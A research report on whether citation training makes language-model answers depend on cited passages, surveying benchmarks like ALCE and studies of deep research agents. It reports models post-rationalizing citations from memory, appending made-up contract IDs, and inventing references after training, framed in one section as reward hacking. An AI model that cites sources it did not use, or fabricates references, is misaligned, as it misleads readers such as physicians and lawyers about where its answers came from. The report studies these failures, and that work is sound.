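# Does training language models to cite evidence make their answers depend on it?

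## What a model's citation claims and what training can change

Language models that answer questions from documents often cite passages from them. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany might answer "The capital of Germany is Berlin [1]", where [1] refers to the first of several passages in its prompt. If passage 1 reads "The capital of Germany is Berlin", it supports the answer, but the model could have written the same answer without any passages because the fact appeared many times in its training data. It may have taken "Berlin" from passage 1, or it may have produced "Berlin" from memory and then cited passage 1 because the wording matched. The output is the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell which happened by checking the passage.

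Developers often train models to write citations like this one. That training could make the answers depend on the cited text, or it could make the citations look right without changing where the answers come from. To tell these outcomes apart, we need some definitions and a little probability.

### How a citation gets into an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever searches a collection of documents for passages that match the question, and a generator, normally a large language model, writes the answer with those passages in its prompt. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), a study of the internal workings of citation, gives the usual reasons for using RAG: models make things up, and many tasks need recent or specialised knowledge. The model's weights still hold what it learned in training, called its parametric memory, and it can draw on both this memory and the passages at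 every word.

Standard RAG gives no references to its sources unless someone builds them in, as Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) point out in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers on generating text with evidence. In 78% of the papers, researchers added citations by asking for them in the prompt. In 45%, they trained the model to cite, most often by supervised fine-tuning on example answers (some did both).

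### Correct citations and faithful ones

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) provides the vocabulary for the Berlin problem. A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the statement it accompanies. It is faithful if, in addition, the model was given the passage and the passage causally affected the model's making that statement. Comparing the answer with the passage cannot reveal this causal influence. Other authors use "answer faithfulness" for what Wallat and colleagues call correctness.

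The definition distinguishes a statement from the claim behind it. Citation markers often cover very short stretches of text, sometimes a single word. In the example, the statement is "Berlin" and the claim is that Berlin is the capital of Germany. The 2025 version requires the passage to support and affect the claim, whereas an earlier version, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), required this only for the statement. The change matters for a passage such as "Berlin has the best night-life", which contains the statement but doesn't support the claim.

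Wallat and colleagues call the memory route post-rationalization. The model produces an answer without using the passages, then searches them for something that fits, perhaps by matching words. The resulting citation is correct if the model picks the sentence about the capital, but wrong if it picks the one about night-life. Support and influence can therefore vary separately, which gives four cases.

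| | The passage supports the claim | The passage does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The passage influenced the answer** | Correct and faithful: the model took "Berlin" from passage 1 and cites it | Incorrect: the model used the passage as context, but the passage does not contain the claim |
| **The passage did not influence the answer** | Correct but unfaithful: "Berlin" came from memory and passage 1 happens to agree | Incorrect: the model answers "Berlin" from memory and cites a passage that gives Bonn as the capital |

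A citation in the top right cell is unfaithful even though the model used the passage, because the definition of faithfulness also requires support. In ordinary speech one might call such a citation honest, but under this definition no incorrect citation can be faithful. This report uses "reliance" when only the causal question is at issue. An answer relies on a passage to the extent that changing or removing the passage would change the answer.

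Because influence is hard to observe, Wallat and colleagues also offer two conditions that any faithful citation should meet. First, if someone alters the relevant information in the cited passage, the model should either change its answer or reach the same answer from another passage or from memory. Second, adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation as long as the answer stays the same. Their experiment tests only the second condition. They left the first to future work because, they say, testing it would require a better understanding of the model's internal processes than current tools allow.

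Under the editing condition, an unchanged answer does not prove that the original answer came from memory. If "Berlin" is changed to "Bonn" in passage 1, a model that had relied on that passage may now answer "Bonn", but it may also find "Berlin" in passage 3, or fall back on memory because the edited sentence looks wrong. All of these are compatible with a faithful original citation. *Cited but Unused* (2026) partly addresses this problem through its definition of "parametric". The experimenters replace the value everywhere in the passages, including titles, and label the claim parametric if the model still reports the old value, which can then come only from memory. This makes the label testable without guessing at intent, but it assumes that a model that answers from memory after the edit also did so before it. A model that relied on the true passage the first time and rejected the false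 one the second time would have both answers labeled parametric.

### Form, support and reliance

Training could improve three separate properties of a cited answer. Form is whether the citation follows the required format and points to a passage that exists, which a short program can check. Support is whether that passage backs the claim, which a person or a second model can check by comparing the two. Reliance is whether the answer depends on the passage. This can't be checked from the finished answer alone, so someone has to change the input and run the model again, or examine the model's internal computations.

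An answer can easily have some of these properties and lack others. "Berlin [2]" has good form but no support if passage 2 is about nightlife. An answer can also rely heavily on a passage without citing it. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) describes the combination that matters most here, in which a model that already has the answer writes it down, then scans the passages and cites the one that fits. The citation then has perfect form and support, but the answer doesn't rely on the passage at all.

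Researchers have mostly measured the properties visible in the text. Schreieder and colleagues sorted 300 evaluation metrics into seven dimensions, none of which they define by causal influence. Some newer work measures the properties separately. *ProvenAI* (2026) independently scores whether the answer is right, whether the cited titles match the expected ones, and whether removing a source changes the answer or the pattern of citations. This last score is broader than reliance because it also counts changes in the citations alone. If a model cited passage 1 and that passage is removed, its citations must change even if it would have answered "Berlin" either way.

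### What each kind of training adjusts

Developers shape a model's behaviour after its initial training on large amounts of text. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the methods into three families. In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives example responses, and each update makes the next token of the example (a word or a piece of one) more probable. The calculation normally excludes the prompt, so in RAG the model is trained to predict the response but not the passages that precede it. Preference training uses pairs of whole responses in which a person or another model preferred one to the other. It raises the probability of the preferred kind, often by first fitting a reward model to the preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own responses, a check such as an exact match against a known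 answer scores them, and the update favours those that score well. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's account *What Broke & Why*, describes the three methods as teaching form, taste and judgment, respectively.

GopherCite, the earliest system of its type in the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, was trained with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback to answer with verbatim quotes from retrieved documents. The rewards were meant to favor correct answers that the quotes explicitly supported. This training covered the form of the citations and their support for the answer, but an answer from memory with a well-chosen quote would have met the same standard.

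### Why training on citations need not reach the answer

The argument that follows is reasoning about how the training signals work, and no experiment stands behind it. Take a model that writes its answer and then the citation. The chain rule of probability splits the chance of the whole output in two:

p(answer, citation | question, passages) = p(answer | question, passages) × p(citation | answer, question, passages)

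We call the two terms on the right the answer factor and the citation factor. Reliance depends only on the answer factor, since an answer relies on the passages only if p(answer | question, passages) changes when the passages do. A model could have an answer factor that ignores the passages, so that p(answer | question, passages) equals p(answer | question) whatever the passages contain, and a citation factor that puts all the probability on a passage that supports the answer whenever there is one. On questions where the retriever finds support for the answer the model would give anyway, every citation is correct even though no answer relies on the passages. High citation correctness therefore does not imply reliance.

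One way to train a model to cite is to fine-tune it with a loss on the citation tokens alone. This loss is the negative logarithm of the citation factor and does not include the answer factor. Training on it can affect the answer only through shared weights. The same network computes both factors, so an update meant for one can change the other. Learning to cite might strengthen whatever carries information from the passages into the output, and answers might then draw on the passages more. It might equally make the model better at matching a finished answer to the passages, which would make post-rationalization more accurate.

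Most fine-tuning data include the answer as well as the citation, and then the loss covers both factors:

loss = − log p(answer | question, passages) − log p(citation | answer, question, passages)

This can be a very weak signal for training the model to rely on the passages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.99 from memory alone, but has not learned to cite and spreads its probability evenly over four passages. The loss is about 0.01 on "Berlin" and 1.39 on the citation, so nearly all the possible improvement is in the citation. The loss on "Berlin" is also the same whether the 0.99 came from passage 1 or from memory. When the model does not already have the answer, the loss on the answer tokens is high, and the model can learn to predict them either by reading the passage or by memorising the training answers. So the choice of training questions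 may matter as much as the presence of citations in the examples.

Direct preference optimization, a common method of preference training, compares the log-probabilities of the two responses in a pair without using a reward model. If both responses say "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and differ only in the citation that follows, the answer's probability is the same on each side and cancels, leaving only a comparison of the two citations. If the answers differ, their probabilities don't cancel, and training can change them.

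A reward on the whole output does act on both factors. In the basic form of reinforcement learning, the update follows the average, over responses the model has written, of

reward × (gradient of log p(answer | question, passages) + gradient of log p(citation | answer, question, passages))

so that a well-rewarded response becomes more probable in its answer and in its citation alike. Whether the answers come to rely on the passages then depends on what earns the reward. Take a reward for support. Where memory and passages agree, "Berlin [1]" collects it by either route, and the model has no reason to change route. Where they conflict, say because every passage names Bonn, "Berlin [1]" fails the check and "Bonn [1]" passes, and training shifts the answer towards the passages. A support reward can thus teach reliance through the conflicts in its training data, if there are any, while teaching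 nothing of the kind on the questions where everyone agrees. A reward for form alone gives "Berlin [1]" and "Bonn [1]" the same score and so does not favour either answer.

Whether the argument above applies depends on whether the model writes the citation before or after the answer. If a model selects its evidence first, its answer is conditioned on the citation, so the argument does not apply without changes. Long answers combine both orders, because the citation for one sentence is already in the text when the model writes the next.

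### Why it matters to someone who checks

For a simple fact with one authoritative source, it seems enough that the cited passage supports the claim, however the model came by its answer. How the model reached the answer matters more when the evidence is harder to judge. Wallat and colleagues point to law and medicine, where the documents are complex and a quick check for agreement may miss what counts. They want readers to be able to trust an answer because of the sources that went into it. A model that starts from its answer and then looks for support also has no need to weigh the passages that disagree. When an answer comes from memory, Wallat and colleagues would have the model omit the citation or name "model memory" as the source.

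Citations also increased readers' reported trust, even when the citations were random, in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025). Participants saw a commercial chatbot's answers with no citations, one or five, some relevant and some random. Trust was lower among participants who checked the citations.

That suggests checking citations as a remedy, but a study of physicians makes it look less safe. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a RAG system for dermatology and gave 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each, 736 decisions in all. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the system's answer with the passages it cited, had to rate whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or revised their own. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to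 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

When physician and system disagreed and one of them was right, physicians were more likely to change their answer if they had judged at least one citation supportive. When the system was right, physicians switched to the correct answer in 93 of 121 cases with perceived support and in 17 of 50 without it. When the physician was right, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases without perceived support, but in only 8 of 23 with it. In the other 15, they gave up the correct answer after judging that a citation supported the system's wrong one.

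These last figures rest on 48 decisions, and the confidence intervals are wide (17% to 53% with perceived support, 79% to 100% without). They are also observational, because the experimenters did not vary support. The physicians rated it after seeing the system's answer, so a physician already inclined to defer may have rated the passages more favorably. No group saw the answers without citations. Chanda and colleagues therefore claim only that perceived support predicted deference, and they call for experiments that vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citation separately.

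Chanda and colleagues also did not test whether the passages the model listed had shaped its answers. The model was instructed to answer only from the passages provided and to list the ones it had used. The physicians could not tell whether it had done so, because they saw only an answer and some text beside it.

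## How citation benchmarks score a citation

Researchers usually judge a model's citations with benchmarks that measure whether the cited sources support the model's statements. The best known is ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), which Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Of the 19 evaluation frameworks in the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, only ALCE and G-Eval, a general method for grading text with a language model, appear in more than one study. Papers on citation training also report ALCE scores, including *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024), and some researchers use support scores as the training reward.

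### The "according to" test

ALCE builds on a standard for human annotators called Attributable to Identified Sources, which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A sentence s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, s". Suppose the source gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album, "Wonderwall Music", as November 1968. The sentence "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" is then attributable to the source, because the listener can work out his age from the two dates. The meaning of "He was 25 years old" depends on context, so annotators first have to identify who "he" is and what time the sentence refers to.

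Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether the sentence is true, and they leave the quality of the source to other measures. A passage that wrongly names Bonn as the capital would therefore make "The capital is Bonn" attributable. The test's only inputs are a source and a sentence, so it also doesn't measure how the sentence was produced.

### ALCE's two citation scores

Gao and colleagues automated this test in a benchmark called ALCE. It uses 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: ASQA, whose ambiguous factual questions need several short answers; QAMPARI, whose answers are lists; and ELI5, whose how and why questions come from Reddit. A system has to find 100-word passages in Wikipedia or a large web collection, then write an answer with at most three citations per sentence. ALCE scores the answer's fluency, its correctness against a reference, and its citations.

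It checks citations with a support checker called TRUE, an NLI model with 11 billion parameters. φ(text, s) is 1 if TRUE classifies the text as entailing the sentence s, and 0 otherwise.

Citation recall measures how much of the answer has support:

1. A sentence without citations has recall 0.
2. For any other sentence, join all the passages it cites into one text. Recall is φ(joined text, s).
3. The answer's recall is the average over its sentences.

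Citation precision penalises citations that contribute nothing:

1. If a sentence has recall 0, each of its citations has precision 0.
2. If it has recall 1, test each citation c alone, then test the sentence's other citations without c. When φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(the others, s) = 1, c is "irrelevant" and has precision 0. Otherwise it has precision 1.
3. The answer's precision is the average over its citations.

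As an invented example, take a prompt with three passages. Passage 1 reads "The capital of Germany is Berlin", passage 2 "Berlin has the best night-life", and passage 3 "Berlin, the German capital, lies on the river Spree". The model writes three sentences:

| Sentence | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Germany is Berlin [1][3]. | 1 | [1]: 1, [3]: 1 |
| Berlin lies on the river Spree [2][3]. | 1 | [2]: 0, [3]: 1 |
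| Berlin has about 3.7 million inhabitants [2]. | 0 | [2]: 0 |
| **Whole answer** | **2/3 = 67%** | **3/5 = 60%** |

In the first sentence, passage 3 is redundant but doesn't lower the score, because it supports the sentence by itself. Gao and colleagues chose this rule because people often cite several sources for credibility, and readers may want more than one for something like medical advice. In the second sentence, passage 2 is irrelevant because it doesn't mention the river and passage 3 is enough without it. Passage 2 doesn't give the population figure in the third sentence, though the figure may well be true.

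The precision rule also accepts citations that support a sentence only in combination. If one passage gives Harrison's birthday and another gives the album's date, neither alone supports the sentence about his age, but removing either one leaves the sentence unsupported, so both get full credit. If the other citations already support the whole sentence, though, ALCE wrongly counts a passage that supports only part of it as irrelevant, a flaw that Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

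### What changes with a different checker

*LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) adapts these scores to long documents in a benchmark called LongBench-Cite. The benchmark has 1,000 questions in English and Chinese from six datasets, whose average document length ranges from about 4,600 words to over 35,000 words or characters. Models cite single sentences or short runs of sentences instead of 100-word passages. GPT-4o replaces the NLI model for checking support and can give half marks for recall when the citations support only part of a sentence. A citation counts as precise if it supports at least part of the sentence, whatever the sentence's recall score. Linking sentences such as "In summary, ..." need no citation. The benchmark also records the average length of the cited text, because a model could otherwise score well by citing the whole document.

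These choices can change an answer's scores substantially. Suppose the third sentence in the example were "Berlin has the best night-life and about 3.7 million inhabitants [2]". The answer would still score 67% for recall and 60% for precision under ALCE. Under LongBench-Cite, the sentence would get half credit for recall and its citation full credit for precision, which would raise the answer's scores to 83% and 80%.

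The checkers also differ in how well they agree with human annotators. Gao and colleagues found a Cohen's kappa of 0.698 between ALCE's recall judgments and those of annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On LongBench-Cite's longest documents, Zhang and colleagues measured a kappa of only 0.247 for ALCE's method and 0.593 for GPT-4o. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) concludes that a reported rate of unsupported citations depends on the checker as well as the model, and proposes calibrating each checker against human labels before relying on it.

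### Full marks for an answer from memory

A better checker would not make these scores show whether a model relied on the passages it cites, because neither formula includes what the model would have written without them. If a model writes "The capital of Germany is Berlin" from memory and cites passage 1, the checker receives the passage and the sentence and returns 1, so recall and precision are both 100%. The checker would receive the same two texts if the model had copied the sentence from the passage.

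In one of Gao and colleagues' baselines, ChatGPT answered from memory, with no passages in its prompt, and a retrieval model then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. The passages could not have influenced these answers, yet citation recall was 26.7% on ASQA, 15.5% on ELI5 and 10.0% on QAMPARI. When ChatGPT had five passages in its prompt and wrote its own citations, recall was 73.6%, 51.1% and 20.5%.

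That gap suggests that, across systems, the score probably tracks reliance to some extent. Gao and colleagues found that the answers from memory were often correct but worded unlike any retrieved passage, which made them hard to match. They also tested a small model that read five passages before answering and got its citations from the same matching procedure. Its citation recall on ASQA was 58.1%, although its answers were less often correct than ChatGPT's answers from memory. The models differ in other ways, including the small one's training on ASQA, but reading the passages seems to bring an answer's wording closer to them. This correlation between systems does not show which sentences of a given answer depend on their passages. A model that sees the passages can also choose a better match for a remembered answer than this simple procedure did.

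A separate citation model can also score as well as the model that wrote the answer. In *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B wrote answers with citations to ALCE questions. The experimenters then removed the citations and had an adapted 8-billion-parameter Granite model add new ones. Llama's citations had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of recall and precision) of 59.7, and Granite's had 59.8. Granite had not helped write the answers, so it could only look for passages that fit them.

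ALCE's other scores guard against some shortcuts. A system that returns the top passage and cites it gets 99.4% for both citation recall and precision on ASQA, but its fluency score drops sharply. Returning only the passage's first two sentences keeps the answer fluent but leaves out much of what the question asks for. Both shortcuts copy the passage, so their answers depend on it completely. But an answer from memory can also score well on fluency, correctness and citation quality.

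### Working links, matching topics and missing facts

Even support is a hard standard for current systems to meet. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models as deep research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write long reports with citations. They gave the models 130 research questions and used a program to pair each claim in a report with its cited web page. For each pair, they checked whether the link worked, then had a language model judge whether the page was on the claim's topic and whether it supported the claim's facts.

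Among the 11 proprietary models, 94% to 100% of links worked and 81% to 96% of pages matched the topic, but only 39% to 77% supported the facts. GPT-5 Mini had the lowest factual support, at 39%, although 99% of its links worked. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest, at 77%.

Onweller and colleagues call the last measure factual accuracy, but it is closer to citation correctness. A claim fails if the page contradicts or omits it, so a true claim can fail.

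Factual support fell as the agents searched more. GPT-5.4's score fell from 79% with two tool calls, such as web searches, to 17% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. Scores for links and topics stayed above 92% for both models. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models struggle to combine so much material. The researchers' rule for pairing citations with sentences may also contribute, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If longer searches led to reports with more sentences per citation, more claims would fail even if each citation supported the sentence nearest to it.

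None of these results shows whether the agents used the pages they cited. An unsupported claim may come from memory or from misreading the page, and a supported one may come from memory or the page. However, a page that never existed cannot have influenced an answer. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found that 3% to 13% of the links from ten earlier systems were dead and had no trace in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Some of those pages may have existed, because the archive is incomplete.

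### Which agent introduced the error

Deep research systems often divide the work among several agents, so a wrong citation in the final report may have started much earlier. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced such errors through three open-source systems on 20 research questions. In these systems, searcher agents condense web pages, researcher agents write notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the report.

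Hirsch and colleagues began with sentences in the report that their citations did not support. For each one, a language model searched the inputs of the agent that wrote it for supporting text. If the inputs did not support the sentence, the error was a hallucination by that agent. If they did, the checker looked for three citation errors: only uncited text supported the sentence, the agent left out the citation, or it gave too few citations to cover the sentence. If the checker found none of these errors, the procedure moved back to the agent that had supplied the supporting text.

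Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports started with the orchestrator. The researcher had a higher error rate (71% of its sentences in a separate sample, against 31% of the orchestrator's), but many of its errors never reached the report. About 31% of AI-Q's final errors were hallucinations and the rest were citation errors. In TrajectoryKit, which used a much smaller model throughout, 95% were hallucinations. Human annotators gave the same label as the automatic method for 76% of 50 test sentences.

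Two simple fixes to AI-Q followed from the diagnosis. One gave the orchestrator extracts from web pages instead of the researcher's notes, and the other instructed it not to use uncited information. On 50 questions, each fix raised citation recall from about 65% to 70%. The standard errors are three to four points, so some of the gain could be due to chance.

One error type is called "uncited input reliance", but Hirsch and colleagues did not measure reliance in the causal sense. They found text in an agent's input that entailed its output, but did not remove that text and run the agent again. The agent might have written the same sentence without it. The hallucination label comes closer to identifying memory, since a fact missing from every input must have come from somewhere else. However, it misses remembered facts that also appear in the inputs, as in the Berlin case.

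### Why support may be enough

There is a good argument that benchmarks should measure only support, not reliance. A reader who wants to know whether Berlin is the capital can check passage 1, but can't check whether the model relied on it. The passage is equally good evidence whether the model copied from it or found it afterwards, just as a historian may remember a date and then look up a reference for it.

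Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) provide terms for this argument in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. A corroborative attribution names a source that supports an output, while a contributive one names a source that helped produce it, which in their work usually means training data. They see uses for both. A lawyer checking whether a generated document follows local law needs corroborative attribution, and the source need not have been in the training data. Finding out which earlier documents the text borrows from requires contributive attribution. On this view, ALCE measures corroboration reasonably well, and it would be unfair to fault it for not explaining how the model produced its output.

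The argument works best for a reader who opens the passage and can judge it. It is less useful to someone fixing the system, because, as Worledge and colleagues note, corroboration gives little help in correcting a model once its facts turn out to be wrong. The argument also covers only one of the two main benefits that Gao and colleagues claim for citations. They expect citations to let users verify claims, which requires support, and to help models write text that follows the cited passages, which requires reliance. ALCE's citation scores do not test for reliance.

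Support can also be insufficient for a reader who checks the citations. Suppose passage 1 supports the answer the model remembers and the other four passages contradict it. ALCE gives the checker only the cited text, so an answer that cites passage 1 gets full marks despite the contradiction. Similarly, if a law firm replaces an old statute in its collection with the amended one, its staff need the model's answers to change too. High citation recall on the old collection doesn't guarantee that they will, because the model may have memorized the old statute.

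## Two studies of models that learned the form of a citation without a source

A support score compares an answer with its source, but in two studies from 2026, language models wrote citations with no passages in the prompt. One model learned to end its answers with the ID numbers of contract facts it had never seen. The other study followed a dozen models through successive stages of training as they referred to papers and court cases, many of which did not exist. An answer can't rely on a passage the model doesn't have, so these studies mostly show how much training can affect the form of citations that have no source.

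### Contract answers that end in ID numbers

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection*, set out to produce training questions that require combining several clauses of a contract. They took 510 legal contracts from a public dataset and set aside 102 for testing. A language model broke each contract into short facts, and a program numbered the facts and linked related ones into chains. A "teacher" model, either Gemini or DeepSeek, then turned each chain into a question and an answer that cited the facts by number (e.g. ID_412). At this stage, the researchers checked the format of the citations but not whether the cited facts supported the answer.

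They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on up to 80,000 of these questions and answers. The model saw no contract text in training, and at first none in testing either. Two measures describe its citations:

- The citation format rate is the share of answers that contain at least one ID.
- Evidence recall is the share of the IDs in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer, averaged over all questions.

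If the reference answer cites facts 12, 15, 40 and 41, and the model cites 12 and 99, its answer counts in full towards the format rate and has a recall of 25%. The results below are for the questions written by Gemini. Token F1 measures how much the wording of the model's answer overlaps with that of the reference answer.

| Training | Prompt | Format rate | Evidence recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
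| None | Question only | 54.0% | 2.7% | 21.7% |
| 20,000 examples | Question only | 63.3% | 2.7% | 22.6% |
| 80,000 examples | Question only | 89.0% | 2.3% | 38.6% |
| 80,000 examples | Question and retrieved clauses | 8.3% | 2.5% | 28.4% |
| 80,000 examples, plus 20,000 with clauses | Question only | 95.6% | 2.4% | 42.7% |
| 80,000 examples, plus 20,000 with clauses | Question and retrieved clauses | 20.6% | 2.5% | 45.6% |

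With DeepSeek as the teacher, the format rate rose from 51% to 86% and recall stayed at about 0.4%. Adding retrieved clauses to the prompt cut the format rate to 3–4%.

Chen and colleagues call this pattern "citation-as-suffix". They think the model learned to end its answers with ID numbers without locating the evidence. More training data reinforced this pattern but did not improve the choice of IDs. Much of the improvement in the answers may also be stylistic. Token F1 rose by 17 points on the contract questions, but by at most about 0.6 points on two general benchmarks that also require combining facts.

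The model already wrote IDs in about half its answers before any fine-tuning, presumably because the prompt asked for them.

### Whether the model could have known the IDs

A program had assigned the IDs as consecutive integers, and the test contracts were not in the training data. Given a question about an unseen contract, the model had no way to work out whether the termination clause was fact 412 or fact 9,306. Recall would have stayed near zero however well the model had learned to connect facts with their IDs, so recall below 3% can't show that it failed to learn which evidence goes with which answer.

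Chen and colleagues report recall only for the test contracts. Questions about the training contracts would have been a fairer test, because the model had at least seen the numbers next to the facts in those contracts.

The format rate still rose, and the model wrote IDs in 89% of its answers when it had no means of knowing the right ones. A plausible reason is that every training answer contains the letters "ID", so the model can reduce its training loss by learning to predict them from the format alone, while it can predict the digits that follow only if it has memorised them. Chen and colleagues warn that a reader without legal training could think such an answer is backed by real legal authority, and they call the system unsafe to deploy where that could happen. Their warning applies whether or not the model could have done better.

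The fall in the format rate when clauses were added is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues argue that a model that grounded its answers in evidence would cite at least as reliably when the evidence was in its prompt. That is true only if the clauses came with their IDs, and Chen and colleagues do not say whether they did. The program had numbered the extracted facts, not the clauses, so plain contract text would not contain the numbers. If the IDs were missing, the model was right to leave them out, and its mistake was writing them when it had no contract text. If the IDs were there, the model failed to copy them from its prompt.

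An answer without IDs has a recall of zero, so dividing recall by the format rate gives the average recall of the answers that do cite. For the Gemini questions, this is 2.6% without clauses and about 30% with them. About 80% of the answers lost their IDs, yet total recall did not fall. On balance, the citations that disappeared had added nothing to recall, and a reader would have been better off without them.

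A random guess among the 16,672 facts from the test contracts would almost never be right, so it is odd that the model got any IDs right. Some questions may mention their own IDs, because the IDs were in the teacher model's input when it wrote the questions. This is a guess, but it would explain why recall barely changes from row to row and why the model did no worse before fine-tuning.

The mixed training in the last two rows only partly fixed the citation format. The model still cited in 96% of its answers when it was given no clauses and in 21% when it was given them. But its answers were now slightly closer to the reference when it had the clauses (token F1 of 45.6% against 42.7%). This is weak evidence that the model was using the contract text, even though most of those answers cited nothing. Token F1 also depends on style, so the difference may have another cause.

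### Training that gives the model something to recall

A model can learn to name the right document from memory if its training connects the document's facts with an identifier. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* with 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document had an ID built from the surnames in it. One document, which mentioned Lora Johnston's job at Microsoft Teams, had the ID "bro-goo-aus-joh".

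The training had two stages:

1. A small model with 1.1 billion parameters read all the documents with their IDs inserted.
2. It then practised answering questions and citing IDs, but only for half of the documents.

The test questions came from the other half, whose documents and IDs the model had read but never practised citing. When its answer was correct, its first choice of ID was also correct 47.3% of the time. With random eight-digit numbers as IDs, the figure was 39.8%, so arbitrary numbers alone don't explain the near-zero recall in the contract study. However, Khalifa and colleagues made the task easier by restricting the model to IDs that existed in the training data.

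On the test half, the model cited well when the document's ID followed every sentence, but poorly when the ID appeared only once, at the beginning or the end. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that a single ID becomes attached to the document as a whole, whereas a question concerns one fact. A single ID at the end was enough, however, if the model also learned to recite the rest of the document between its answer and the citation. The practice in answering and citing was otherwise the same, so the difference came from whether earlier training had tied each fact to its ID.

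Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, used real documents instead of invented biographies, with titles as the identifiers. Repeating the identifier after each fact, which had worked on the biographies, hardly helped with real documents. A method they call active indexing did help. It also trains the model on synthetic questions that go from a title to the facts in the document and from facts back to the title. The table gives their results for a model with 7 billion parameters, which practised citing in the same way in all three cases.

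| Training before the citation practice | Citation precision, invented documents | Citation precision, scientific papers | Answer score, scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 0.6% | 65.9 |
| Title added at the end of the text | 2.4% | 2.4% | 65.7 |
| Active indexing | 24.4% | 32.6% | 66.6 |

The first row most closely matches the contract study, because the model learned to cite without first learning what to cite. Its answers about scientific papers were nearly as good as those in the last row, but almost none of its citations named the right paper. Evidently, the answers and citations depend on different things the model has learned, and practice in citing teaches it only the form of a citation.

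Wikipedia is an exception. On ASQA, where the sources are Wikipedia articles, citation precision was already 20.0% without any indexing and rose to 30.9% with it. Huang and colleagues point out that models have memorised many Wikipedia titles and can often guess a title because it is the name of the article's subject. In a separate experiment, they checked whether active indexing also amounted to guessing titles. Precision was still about 40% on invented documents whose titles were hard to guess, compared with 56% where the title was easy to guess.

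A correct citation of this kind may be stronger evidence of an answer's origin than a correct citation in RAG. In the biography experiment, each fact was in only one document (apart from reshuffled copies), so the correct ID identifies the only document the model could have learned it from. With real documents, the same fact may appear in many places, and the model may not have learned it from the one it cites. The equivalent of removing a passage in RAG would be to retrain the model without the cited document and see whether the answer changes.

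### Invented references at successive stages of training

The IDs in the contract study followed a made-up scheme. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) studied ordinary references, which a reader might try to look up. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. If raters prefer answers that look well sourced and don't check the sources, training on their preferences could teach a model to invent references. Naboulsi registered his hypotheses and analysis before querying any model.

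He wrote 900 questions, 300 each from US federal case law, academic research and medicine. Each field had 100 questions of each of three types:

- Known sources: the right reference exists and is widely cited.
- Obscure sources: it exists, but only 2 to 49 other works cite it.
- No source: the question concerns something made up, so no correct reference exists.

Twelve open-weight models answered every question without retrieval. They were four versions each of the smaller Tülu 3, the larger Tülu 3 and OLMo 2: the base model, and the model after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and at the end of post-training. A program looked up the references in bibliographic and legal databases, and a language model with web search reviewed most of them. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its references was, so an answer without references counted as not fabricated.

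On the questions with obscure sources, the estimated rate of fabrication rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final ones. Most of the increase had occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Across all questions, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times those of the base models after that stage and 17 times after preference training, and they stayed at that level afterward.

These numbers are easy to misread because base models rarely cite anything. The next table uses Naboulsi's counts over all questions and prompts. The last column, calculated here from those counts, gives the share of citing answers that are fabricated.

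| Family | Answers with references, base → final | Fabricated answers, base → final | Fabricated among answers with references |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 5% → 76% | 3% → 49% | 62% → 63% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 21% → 80% | 9% → 53% | 44% → 65% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 19% → 84% | 9% → 41% | 48% → 48% |

The final models cited far more often than the base models, but in two of the three families, an answer with references was no more likely to contain a fake one. Only the smaller Tülu model also became less reliable when it cited. The comparison is rough, since base and final models may cite on different questions, but it resembles the contract study in that training made citations common without making them more accurate.

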